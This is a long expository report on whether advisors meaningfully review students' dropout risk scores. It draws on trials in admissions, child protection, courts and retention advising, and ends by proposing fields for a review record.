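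Review can become rubber-stamping when a form makes accepting a flag easier than rejecting it. Some forms let a reviewer accept with one click but require a written reason for disagreeing. If an explanation takes three minutes, rejecting the 53 or so false positives among Martin's 80 flags would take him more than two and a half hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

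Review can become rubber-stamping when reviewers have too little information to question a score, or can see that it is wrong but lack the authority to act. At a Canadian college described in *This is not a data problem* (2024), advisors see a student's risk category but not the predicted probability. They can't tell a student just over the threshold from one far above it, so they have little basis for questioning either flag. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

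### Rejecting a sound score

In the classic study of algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed the human alternative.

Nearly every retention advisor will see such a mistake in the first week. If 34% of flags are correct, as in the earlier example of 1,000 students, the chance that an advisor's first five flags are all correct is 0.34⁵, or about 0.5%. Some correct flags will also look like mistakes because the advisor's help kept the student enrolled. Yet flagged students in that example leave at about nine times the rate of unflagged students, so an advisor who stops using the flags loses a useful guide to whom to contact.

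It helps to tell advisors in advance how often a flag is right. An advisor who expects two out of three flagged students to stay enrolled has no reason to stop trusting the scores when the first one stays.

A college also needs to count both how often advisors follow incorrect scores and how often they fail to follow correct ones, since training that makes advisors more sceptical can reduce the first error while increasing the second. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, measures both errors, as automation bias and algorithm aversion respectively. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, so results from one kind of reviewer may not hold for another.

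### The admissions experiment

The closest field evidence comes from a highly selective US university that used algorithmic scores in its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Test scores had become scarcer during the pandemic while applications rose, and the university wanted another signal to help its application readers divide their attention. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission. Both used the same technique and kinds of data, but one was trained on one year of past applicants and the other on two. Readers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10, alongside the essays, recommendation letters and school records.

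The two models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, a random draw decided which model's score the readers saw. The readers did not know which model had produced the score, and the experiment did not show them how uncertain it was. The experiment tested whether an arbitrary difference in the score changed their decisions. If readers were relying on the score, applicants should have done better when the draw selected the higher of their two scores.

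Any advantage from having readers see the higher score was small. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, about 4.4% got in when readers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened. Applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model also showed no overall advantage.

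This is good evidence against mechanical acceptance, but it doesn't rule out some influence. An effect of about one percentage point is within the margin of error, and would raise an applicant's chance of admission from roughly 4% to 5%, which is small in absolute terms but a relative increase of a quarter. Also, about seven in ten of the disagreements were only one or two points on the ten-point scale, and a reader could reasonably treat a 5 and a 6 alike.

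The readers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored small differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether readers would have caught a badly wrong score, because neither model was known to be worse.

The result may not apply to advising. The admissions readers were experienced, had a full file for every applicant, and used a score that never advanced or eliminated anyone automatically. A retention advisor often opens a file only because the student has a flag, and may know little about a student who has not been in touch.

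### Advisors checking a chatbot's drafts

Some advisors now review a chatbot's draft reply to a student instead of a score. In *AdvisingWise*, Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of the chatbot they had called AdvisorX. This version lists the sources for each draft and, if information is missing, adds a note that only the advisor can see. The advisor can edit the draft or approve it with one click before the student receives anything.

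In a study by Jiang and colleagues, eight computer science advisors at a private US university, four staff and four faculty, each reviewed drafts for four prepared questions in a session of about an hour. No real students were waiting for the answers. The study reports the advisors' ratings and comments, but not their edits, the errors they let through or the time each review took, so it can't show how well they checked the drafts.

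All eight advisors trusted the draft about academic credit for work placements, which the handbook covers directly, and seven were willing to leave such questions to the chatbot. They were more divided over the draft for a student who had received a C+ in a networks course. Half wanted to change its tone. One would have made it more urgent, and another would have started by asking whether the student was all right. The draft used words such as "may" because the handbook gave no explicit answer. One advisor treated this caution as incorrect information, while another accepted it because advisors hedge too.

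Some advisors, particularly faculty, did not know the university's rules well enough to tell whether a draft was correct. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured "perceived accuracy", or how much an advisor trusted the answer. An advisor who approves a draft without being able to tell whether it is right is rubber-stamping it, even after reading every word.

In a separate check, an expert rated 19 of the chatbot's answers to test questions, and 16 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Of the other three, two failed to give the student an answer and one was misleading. A reviewer would easily notice a missing answer, so review matters more for catching misleading ones. The prototype used GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. Better drafts would contain fewer mistakes, so advisors would have less reason to keep checking for them.

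### Child protection and the courts

Studies of child protection offer some of the best evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a tool that condenses hundreds of pieces of administrative data into one risk score, with guidelines that strongly encourage workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

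Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether access to a score improved children's lives. They ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

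Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the comparison group. The overall rate of investigation did not change, and workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew workers' attention to things it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The workers appear to have used the score to decide what to look into rather than rubber-stamping it.

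Grimon and Mills suggest that two features of the meetings may have been crucial: the workers had information the algorithm lacked, and they discussed each case as a group. Most retention advisors review flags alone and may know nothing about the student beyond the record until the student replies.

Research on courts shows why a college shouldn't judge its reviewers by how often they agree with the score. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges who received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for pretrial decisions, followed its recommendations 70% of the time. But in an experiment with one judge, Imai and colleagues (2023) found that providing the assessment had little overall effect on decisions. A judge who agrees with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it.

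Frequent overrides don't prove good judgement either, because reviewers may be overriding the wrong cases. Albright (2019) found that judges in Kentucky overrode recommended bail conditions with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable White defendants. Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

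### When accepting a flag is reasonable

In retention work, a wrong high score may result in nothing worse than an unnecessary email. Suppose a flag leads only to a friendly message that takes two minutes to send. Martin would spend less than two hours sending the 53 or so unnecessary messages, while reading all 80 files first would take him 20 hours, so he should accept the flags and send the messages.

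If each flag leads to a 45-minute meeting, the 53 unnecessary meetings would take about 40 hours. Reading the files first saves time if it lets Martin rule out more than half of those meetings. This calculation is rough, because some students who would have stayed still benefit from a meeting, and students who get too many emails learn to ignore them. But it shows that the right amount of review depends on what the college does after a flag. A college can justify messaging every flagged student, provided it doesn't claim that an advisor examined each case.

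A wrongly low risk score is usually more harmful than a wrongly high one, because the student may hear from nobody. *Fairness Theatre* illustrates this with an invented international student who is struggling in his first semester while studying in his third language. The model learned from years in which most international students finished, so it scores him as likely to succeed. His advisor first hears of him when he fails to register for the next term. In the study's data from an Ontario college, international students did consistently receive the highest predicted success rates.

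Most systems never send low scores for review, so an advisor accepts them without doing anything. Reading the files of Martin's 320 unflagged students to find the few who will leave would take 80 hours. Alerts from instructors and a short check-in message to all students take less time and can reach some of those few.

The balance changes if a high score can affect a student's major, financial aid or enrolment. Leah could then lose a place on a nursing programme because of a false positive, and preventing that would be well worth 15 minutes with her file. Accepting flags by default would be indefensible. A false negative, however, might spare a student an unjustified penalty. A college that starts using its scores for a new purpose therefore can't assume that its old review process is good enough.

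### Does human review make flawed tools look safe?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a person to check an algorithm can do harm. Green examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people often can't. As a result, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and government agencies avoid responsibility for the damage.

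If students complain that risk scores are biased, a college could reply that an advisor makes every decision. But advisors can't detect bias against a group by reading one file at a time, so their review doesn't protect students from it. When something goes wrong, the advisor who accepted the score is also easier to blame than the managers who bought the software.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with oversight of the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human review works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

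In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reply that the evidence is mixed and that people have caught errors in automated systems. They argue that oversight reduces risk when the reviewer meets four conditions. Martin would need the power to change what happens to Leah, enough knowledge to see when he should, enough control over his own attention and actions to follow through, and the intention to prevent harm. A college can use these conditions to check its own arrangements. An advisor who has 30 seconds per file and can't see the reasons for a score fails at least one, so in many advising offices the argument supports Green's conclusion.

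Institutions can also plan for reviewers who fail. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux argues that they should design oversight assuming that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Gaube and colleagues propose several layers of oversight, where one person checks individual outputs while others monitor the system's results over time and enforce the rules. In a college, an advisor could deal with Leah's late scholarship payment while an analyst checks whether the scores underestimate risk for a whole group.

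The trial by Grimon and Mills is the strongest evidence against the view that human review is just for show. They also estimate that workers who had the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, although this comparison relies on modelling because the algorithm didn't decide any family's case in the trial. The trial is compatible with Green's proposal, since it is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. It justifies confidence in the teams it studied, which held morning meetings and had access to the caller's concerns. An advisor who clears a queue of flags alone would need a separate test.

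## Does acting on the flags keep students enrolled?

Acting on flags keeps students enrolled only if the help that follows works. Colleges flag students who are already likely to leave, so comparing them with unflagged students makes outreach look harmful. Comparing students who answer an advisor's email with those who ignore it makes outreach look better than it is. The best evidence therefore comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the help. Most of these trials found little or no effect on average, and the large gains came from programmes that gave students far more help than usual.

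### Intensive advising at 11 universities

Georgia State's trial of intensive advising was part of a larger trial at 11 public research universities, called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). In 2016 the evaluator, Ithaka S+R, randomly assigned low-income and first-generation students to either a MAAPS advisor or ordinary advising. MAAPS advisors worked on a degree plan with each student, watched for early alerts and got in touch when something went wrong. Most started with 150 students or fewer. Ordinary advising usually meant larger caseloads, shorter meetings and less outreach.

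Six years later, Ithaka S+R looked up 10,037 of the students in national enrolment records, so students who had transferred and graduated elsewhere still counted as graduates. In both groups, 70% had graduated (*p* = 0.692). The share who had graduated or were still enrolled at least half-time was 76% with intensive advising and 77% without it (*p* = 0.113). With about 5,000 students in each group, the margin of error on the difference in graduation rates is roughly two percentage points, so the trial rules out a large average benefit.

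Two universities had results that differed from the rest:

| Students and outcome | Ordinary advising | Intensive advising | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State, graduated | 61% | 68% | 0.018 |
| Georgia State, Black students, graduated | 55% | 70% | 0.002 |
| Georgia State, other students, graduated | 68% | 69% | 0.823 |
| UC Riverside, graduated | 78% | 77% | 0.722 |
| UC Riverside, graduated or still enrolled | 85% | 80% | 0.060 |

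The drop at Riverside came mostly from the final term, when 38 students in the ordinary group were still working towards a degree, compared with 20 in the intensive group. Ithaka S+R could not explain it.

Both results could be due to chance. Ithaka S+R counted any *p* below 0.10 as significant and tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities. If the advising had no effect anywhere, about two of the 22 tests would still be expected to come out significant, and two did, one good and one bad. For graduation alone, the chance that at least one of the 11 universities would show a result as strong as Georgia State's is 1 − (1 − 0.018)¹¹, or about 18%.

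But Georgia State led the project and had modelled the programme on its own advising, so it was the obvious place among the 11 to expect success before anyone saw the data. Its effect was about eight points better than that at the other ten. Ithaka S+R gives that gap a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of less than one point, which looks too small because the standard error for Georgia State's own effect is three points. Even with a standard error of three points, the gap would be hard to put down to chance (*p* of about 0.01). The gain at Georgia State is probably real, although the best result of 11 is likely to overstate the true effect.

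### What was different about Georgia State?

One explanation is that Georgia State ran the programme for longer than the other universities. Ithaka S+R reports that it ran for six years at Georgia State and three at the others. However, the same report also gives spring 2020 as the end of the programme at Georgia State, which would make it four years.

Small caseloads explain less, since most MAAPS advisors at every university started with them. Staff turnover later pushed caseloads well above 150 at six of the universities, but Georgia State's advisors did not contact their students more often than MAAPS advisors elsewhere.

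Central advising is a more plausible explanation for Georgia State's result. The MAAPS advisor there was the student's only advisor. At eight other universities, students kept a departmental advisor as well, and many preferred that person or did not understand the MAAPS advisor's role. But one other university made the MAAPS advisor the only advisor, and its students did not gain significantly. Some universities also had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. Georgia State probably benefited from a combination of things it had spent years building, and another college can't copy that combination by hiring a few advisors.

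Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students at Georgia State gained more because they got more advising. Over four years they averaged 23.3 contacts with their advisor, compared with 21.2 for other students. Two extra contacts seem too few to explain why Black students gained 15 points and other students gained one.

The students who received ordinary advising at Georgia State also had advisors, alerts and outreach. The seven-point gain therefore measures what more intensive advising added to a system that already acted on flags. It doesn't show what the flags themselves achieved, or whether the judgement visible in some of the advisors' logs contributed to the gain.

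### Giving counsellors better information

A Dutch trial comes much closer to testing the score by itself. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment at a large university, where an early-warning system gave counsellors risk information about individual first-year students. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling that used it did not reduce dropout or improve academic performance.

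The counsellors may already have known who was struggling, or they may have learned it from the system but had no effective help to offer. Plak and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and suggest that counsellors may also need recommended ways of counselling and feedback they can act on. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that predicting an outcome is different from finding out which problem to fix.

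Randomised trials in US high schools were not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one by Faria and colleagues (2017), which covered 73 schools and roughly 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. About half of the schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, slightly fewer of their pupils were chronically absent, but the systems had not reduced suspensions or the share of pupils with low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools by Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) had similar results. Both trials were too short to follow most pupils to graduation, and schools in the larger trial had serious difficulty getting their systems running.

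### More alerts and a compulsory meeting

Integrated Planning and Advising for Student Success (iPASS) is a grant programme that helps colleges redesign advising around technology. *Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of an enhanced version with 8,011 students at three colleges that already had iPASS grants. All the students had access to the existing tools. For two semesters, one group also got more messages, a push to meet an advisor and, at two of the colleges, more early alerts.

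| College | Enrolled in fourth semester, enhanced | Enrolled in fourth semester, standard | Credits, enhanced | Credits, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresno State | 83.3% | 80.4% | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| UNC Charlotte | 77.6% | 77.7% | 46.3 | 46.2 |
| Montgomery County Community College | 29.0% | 30.1% | 12.5 | 13.4 |

None of the differences in enrolment is significant. The What Works Clearinghouse (2021), a US Department of Education service that reviews education research, gave the trial its top rating for design and also found no significant positive effect.

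However, the trial tested only a small change. Students in the enhanced group had zero to two more meetings with an advisor than the other students. Many advisors ran their meetings the same way for both groups because they did not want to treat their own students differently. At Charlotte, an error in the predictive model gave many students the wrong probability of graduating, so the trial included some who were not at risk. When advisors had a long list of alerts, many contacted only the students with several flags or the greatest apparent need.

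At Montgomery County, acting on the flags seems to have lowered enrollment. The college had used a model to select students with a low or moderate risk of leaving, and it blocked those in the enhanced group from registering for the next semester until they had met an advisor. In the second semester, 52.2% of them were enrolled, compared with 55.8% of the standard group, and the gap was slightly larger in the third. Advisors said classes rarely fill up, so students had little reason to come in early. Miller and colleagues think the block discouraged some students from registering. The college later removed it.

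Miller and colleagues contrast these results with the Accelerated Study in Associate Programs at the City University of New York, which nearly doubled graduation rates. Its students met an advisor 38 times in their first year, about 32 more times than students in the comparison group. A version at three Ohio colleges, which required two meetings a month in the first semester, also produced large gains. Students in an earlier Ohio programme were asked to meet an advisor twice a semester and received $150 after the second meeting. That programme raised registration modestly but had no lasting effect.

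If Martin saw all 80 of his flagged students 38 times a year, for 45 minutes each time, he would need 2,280 hours. That is more than a full-time job, and he has 320 other students. He could use the scores to choose students for such a programme, but he would still need the time to run it.

### Adding a coach to the alerts

*Success Coaching Impact on Retention for Community College Students* (Price, Valentine and Leader, 2021) reports a trial in which ten North Carolina community colleges randomly assigned half of more than 10,700 new students to a success coach. Software sent both groups alerts about attendance and grades. The coaches also received these alerts, used risk scores to decide whom to contact first, and helped students with matters such as childcare, transport and food.

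Students with a coach were 4% more likely, in relative terms, to stay enrolled for two academic years. If 40 of every 100 students without a coach stayed that long, about 42 of every 100 with a coach would. Price and colleagues accepted results with a *p* of up to 0.10, so the evidence for this gain is weaker than you might expect from a trial this size.

The gains were larger at colleges where the same coaches stayed throughout the study. Coached students there were 8% more likely to be enrolled in their second spring and 12% more likely to complete a credential. Lasting relationships with coaches may explain this, but the colleges that kept their coaches were not randomly selected and may have been better run in other ways. Black students with a coach were 18% more likely to stay for two years. This and the Georgia State result make it more plausible that personal support particularly helps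 Black students, although MAAPS as a whole found no significant gain among them.

In contrast, an earlier study by Hall (2017), *The Impact of Proactive Student-Success Coaching Using Predictive Analytics*, found that coaching at one community college had no significant overall effect on grades or on whether students returned in the spring. The college offered coaching only to students for whom a model predicted low Bs or Cs, a group much like the "murky middle" that Calhoun-Brown wants advisors to reach. Hall compared them with similar students just above and just below that range.

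The study was not randomised. Coaching raised the chance of returning by an estimated 5.7 percentage points relative to the stronger students, but the range of uncertainty runs from about −1 to 13. Four of the 40 subgroup analyses were significant, when chance alone would produce about two. It is therefore unclear whether coaching helps students in the middle band. Susnjak and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Hall and others as showing that such coaching improved persistence.

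The most encouraging trial of outreach based on a score comes from the Open University in Britain. Susnjak and colleagues report that Herodotou and colleagues (2020) randomly chose which students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing would receive a motivational contact. Significantly more of the contacted students stayed. Outreach can therefore work for at least some students at a university where most study at a distance.

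### Supported students at Massey University

Susnjak and colleagues' own evaluation covers a more recent system at Massey University. Between 2022 and 2024, a central team used daily predictions to help choose which students to contact by email, phone or text. Most of the 1,859 students the team supported had a single recorded case. The researchers matched each supported student with up to two unsupported students in the same programme who had a similar predicted chance of success, similar grades and a similar background. They then adjusted for remaining differences.

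Supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses in the year of the support (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.34). They had also completed 7.9 percentage points more of their qualification, but the interval for that difference includes zero (−1.4 to 17.6). The study did not directly measure whether students stayed enrolled.

There is another reason to doubt the comparison. Supported students had failed 3.60 fewer courses than their matches over their whole time at the university, up to the end of the year of the support. Only 0.78 of that difference arose in that year, so about 2.8 must have come from earlier years. Very few students had support in more than one year, and a phone call can't prevent failures in earlier years, so the supported students had probably been doing better from the start, in ways that the matching missed. Staff may also have called the students who seemed most likely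 to respond, and matching on recorded data can't correct for that.

### Wisconsin's high-risk label

In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues could study whether a label affected graduation itself, using records for about 215,000 pupils whom the state had scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. The scores ranked pupils roughly correctly but underestimated almost everyone's chance of graduating.

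Ranking pupils by score was less reliable across racial groups. White pupils with a score of about 35 out of 100 graduated at the same rate, 80%, as other pupils with a score of about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races, as in the Virginia colleges that Bird and colleagues studied.

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label affected graduation by comparing pupils on either side of its cut-off. Pupils just below the cut-off were "high risk" and nearly identical pupils just above it were "moderate", so a jump in graduation at that point would be due to the label and whatever the school did in response. Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6.

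An effect of five points would matter a great deal, since it is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. The analysis included districts that had logged in to the system as little as once a year, so some schools may have ignored the label. It also compares pupils with different labels only near the cutoff. A counsellor who treated scores of 75 and 76 alike might have helped both pupils without creating a difference in graduation rates there.

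The state defended its false alarms by arguing that some high-risk pupils graduated because schools had helped them. Nearly 70 of every 100 high-risk pupils graduated. Even if the top of the estimate's confidence interval applied to all high-risk pupils, the label would account for only about 12 of those graduates, so most of the false alarms were pupils who would have graduated anyway.

### Would targeting schools work as well?

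Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything the state knew about each pupil, and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as its size, its average test scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils. Among the 11% of pupils ranked most at risk, 61% graduated when the individual model did the ranking and 68% when the school-based model did.

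The individual model was more accurate, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters. If help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, the state would help 4,400 pupils and gain 220 graduates with either the individual or the school-based approach. The school-based approach is also cheaper and easier to explain, and it allows for measures that can't be given to a single pupil, such as smaller classes.

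The argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups. Suppose instead that, of the pupils who would not otherwise graduate on time, the help enables one in eight to do so. The individual model's group contains 1,716 such pupils and the school-based group 1,408, so the state would gain about 215 on-time graduates by helping the first group and 176 by helping the second. However, Perdomo and colleagues suggest that pupils in the school-based group, who had better test scores and attendance, may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating.

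Targeting by school also misses struggling pupils in successful districts. One in ten test pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but fell outside the school-based high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues reply that schools in these districts have more staff time for each struggling pupil. That is plausible, but someone still has to identify which pupils are struggling.

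A state can use school-level data to decide where to pay for another counsellor, but the counsellor still has to review individual cases to find out why a pupil has stopped coming. If Wisconsin had spent less on prediction and more on counsellors, its pupils might have had more individual attention.

The finding may not carry over to universities because it depends on Wisconsin's segregated districts, where five of more than 500 high schools produce 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to a place like New York City. Within one university, every student would get the same institution-level score. The nearest equivalent is to fix a problem that many students share, as Georgia State does by automatically awarding grants of up to $2,500 to clear unpaid balances. Ithaka S+R credits the grants with helping students graduate sooner. Such a grant could have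 cleared Leah's balance without anyone reviewing her score, though it might not have ended her night shifts.

### Separating the score, the review and the help

If Leah returns next term, the score that brought her to Martin's attention, his discovery of the night shifts, and the extra aid may all have contributed. The main studies differ in which of these they varied.

| Study | Score or alert | Person who reviews it | Extra help |
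|---|---|---|---|
| Ithaka S+R | More use of alerts in the treated group | Dedicated advisor for the treated group | More advising and degree planning |
| Plak and colleagues | Risk information for counsellors of the treated group | Counsellors for both groups | No set package |
| Miller and colleagues | More alerts at two of three colleges | Slightly more meetings for the treated group | More messages |
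| Price and colleagues | Automatic alerts for both groups, risk scores for coaches | Coach for the treated group | Coaching and referrals |
| Perdomo and colleagues | High-risk label on one side of the line | School staff on both sides | Up to each school |

The Dutch and Wisconsin studies come closest to testing the score or label alone, and neither shows a clear benefit. The North Carolina trial is the closest to a test of the coach's effect, but a coach saw the scores, used judgement and gave practical help, so the effects of these can't be separated. None of these studies varied only the review while keeping the score and the help the same.

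A trial to isolate the effect of advisors' judgement on retention would randomly assign students the model had already flagged to two groups. In one group, a fixed rule would determine the help each student received, such as a referral to the aid office for an unpaid balance or tutoring for low grades. In the other, an advisor would examine each case and choose from the same list, with the option of doing nothing. Both groups would have the same budget and meetings of the same length, with a script in the fixed-rule group, since a student may stay simply because somebody took an interest. Any difference in retention would then come from the advisor's judgement.

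The trial would need different advisors for the two groups, because advisors who handled both might treat everyone alike, as many did in the iPASS trial. It would also need enough advisors that one exceptional person could not determine the result.

Measuring the effect of the score and the help would take two more groups, one in which students picked at random get the same help and one in which students get only the usual service. The college would have to randomise all its students, including the unflagged ones, and compare retention across whole groups, because the score and a random draw would pick different students for help.

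Even the two-group trial would have to be large. Suppose that 34% of flagged students leave under the fixed rule and that good review would cut this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 2,130 flagged students in each group, or 4,260 in total. At 80 flags per advisor, it would need 53 advisors like Martin, and differences between advisors would raise that number. Few colleges could run such a trial alone in one year, but a group of universities like the one behind MAAPS could.

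## What should the review record contain?

A review record has four uses. The next advisor needs it to continue the student's support. The student needs it to see what the college has written about her and correct what is wrong. The college may need it to explain a decision after the people involved have left or forgotten the details. Analysts need it to check the model and the reviewers. Most published guidance on advising notes is about the first use, so it covers meetings and referrals well but rarely covers risk scores.

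### From the uses to the fields

If Martin leaves in November and a colleague, Priya, takes over his students, she will need to know what Leah told him, what he advised and what he promised to do next. Winona State University's *Taking Appointment Notes* asks for similar details: why the student came, the advice given, any referrals and the agreed follow-up. Boise State also asks for relevant contacts outside appointments, and for enough context in a referral for the other office to act on it. Northeastern State University's sample notes cover phone calls to students who haven't booked an appointment.

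Priya also needs to know how things turned out. Hood College (2025) tells staff to record the outcomes of their efforts to resolve a student's problem. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Notetaking Best Practices Quick Guide* (2026) calls for recording missed appointments and follow-ups from earlier referrals. If the record lists a referral without its result, Priya can't tell whether Leah ever reached the financial aid office.

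For the second use, the record needs the student's own account. UWM allows direct statements from the student where necessary, but students can't see appointment summaries in its platform. The University of Arkansas' *Advising Notes* describes a system in which the advisor can let students view a note and add comments and attachments. The University of Maryland suggests correcting a wrong note by adding a new entry that refers to it. This is better than overwriting the note, because the original shows what the advisor believed when they acted.

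The record should have a separate field for errors in the data. If Martin finds that an unpaid balance is really a late scholarship payment, a sentence in his note helps that student. But next week's score will contain the same error unless he also enters it in a field where someone collects such errors.

The record should include a copy of what the advisor saw, because scores change and may no longer explain the decision. Suppose extra aid clears Leah's balance in October. With the invented weights from the first example, that adds 0.7 back to her *z*, and her risk score falls from 0.38 to 0.23, below the university's threshold of 0.30. Anyone who opened her file in November would see an unflagged student and no reason for Martin's email. Retraining the model or moving the threshold could have the same effect. The software should therefore store the score, threshold, model version and displayed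 factors when the advisor reviews the student.

The record also needs the advisor's decision and the reason for it, even when the decision is to do nothing. Boise State asks advisors to note why they granted an exception. Advisors should likewise give a reason when they close a flag without contacting the student, because that is the decision people are most likely to question if the student leaves.

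The record needs two more fields for checking the reviewers. One is the advisor's own view of the student, with a note of whether the advisor formed it before seeing the score. Without this field, an analyst can't calculate how far the score moved the advisor's estimate. The software could show Martin the file first, ask for his level of concern, and only then reveal the score. Even so, his first view would not be fully independent, because he knows from Leah's presence in the queue that her score is above 0.30. The form also needs an option for "after seeing the score", or advisors who saw the score first will have to give a false answer.

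The other field lists what the advisor consulted besides the score, such as the transcript, the bill or an instructor. An advisor who consulted nothing else had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

Some colleges already expect to analyse their advising notes. North Central State College's *Advising Documentation Policy* describes the notes as a database for statistical analysis of the type, purpose and content of advising contacts. This works well for counting contacts, but it doesn't cover whether an advisor agreed with a prediction.

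In the table below, "inferred" marks a field that follows from one of the four uses but does not come from published advising guidance.

| Field | Who fills it in | Main use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and reviewer | Software | Explanation | Guidance for the date, reviewer inferred |
| Score, threshold, model version and factors as displayed | Software | Explanation, checking | Inferred |
| Advisor's own view, and whether it came before the score | Advisor | Checking | Inferred |
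| Other sources consulted | Advisor | Explanation, checking | Inferred |
| Student's account | Advisor and student | Support, correction | Guidance |
| Decision and reason, including a decision to do nothing | Advisor | Explanation | Guidance for exceptions, otherwise inferred |
| Outreach attempts and replies | Software where possible | Support | Guidance for attempts, replies inferred |
| Referral, and whether the student used it | Advisor | Support, checking | Guidance |
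| Data errors found | Advisor | Correction, checking | Inferred |
| Follow-up date and outcome | Advisor | Support, checking | Guidance for follow-up and outcome, exact date inferred |

### What Georgia State's log captured

Advisors in Georgia State's trial recorded each contact with a student by choosing from fixed lists of prompts, contact methods and actions, and could add a comment. These lists let Schechtman and colleagues count actions across thousands of meetings, which would have been much harder with free text alone.

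But at least 64% of the 5,269 meetings have no comment, and the comments that exist do not always give a reason. Of the 484 comments on meetings in which advisors had worked on a degree plan, only 12 mentioned the plan.

Comments about other actions included reasons more often. Of the 38 comments that mentioned correcting a schedule, 36 included the reason. Advisors seem able to explain a specific action in a sentence when they write about it at all. A short "why?" field next to each ticked action would probably collect more reasons than an open comment box at the end of the form.

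A shorter list of actions, with a definition for each, would also have produced better data. "Other" was the fifth most common entry, and a tick there is useless without a comment. When advisors ticked "adjust course balance", they also ticked "correct schedule" or "progression issues" three-quarters of the time. Schechtman and colleagues suspect that advisors used the overlapping labels inconsistently.

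The biggest gap was that the researchers could not get the scores the advisors had seen. Suppose an entry shows a system alert, a phone call and a request to book an appointment. The advisor may have called because the software predicted that the student needed a lot of support, or may have called despite a reassuring score because the student had missed a meeting. Both cases would produce the same entry, so nobody could tell from the log whether advisors followed the scores.

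The log also covered only contacts with students, so an advisor who looked at an alert, decided the student was fine and did nothing would have left no entry. Those are the clearest cases of an advisor overriding the score. A college that wants evidence of independent judgement has to record them, so its log should have an entry for every alert as well as every meeting.

Schechtman and colleagues recommend that future studies keep the algorithm's outputs and descriptions of how advisors used them. A college that wants to check its own reviews also needs this data.

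### Two notes on one student

Here are two notes that Martin might have written after Leah was flagged on 29 September. The software has already stored her score of 0.38, the threshold, the model version and the two displayed factors (low logins and an unpaid balance).

| Line | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own view | High risk of not returning. | Before seeing the score: some concern. Good quiz grades until mid-September, then two late assignments. |
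| 2. Sources | Risk score. | Grade book, bill, meeting with Leah. |
| 3. Student's account | Low engagement. | Leah said she now works late on weekdays and studies at weekends. She wants to stay, and asked about her bill. |
| 4. Decision and reason | Outreach needed due to high-risk status. | She needs help, but not tutoring, because the work she finishes is good. The problem is time. |
| 5. Outreach | Emailed student. | Emailed 29 September, she replied 30 September, met 2 October. |
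| 6. Referral | Referred to support services. | Financial aid office, to ask whether it can review her package. She went on 6 October. |
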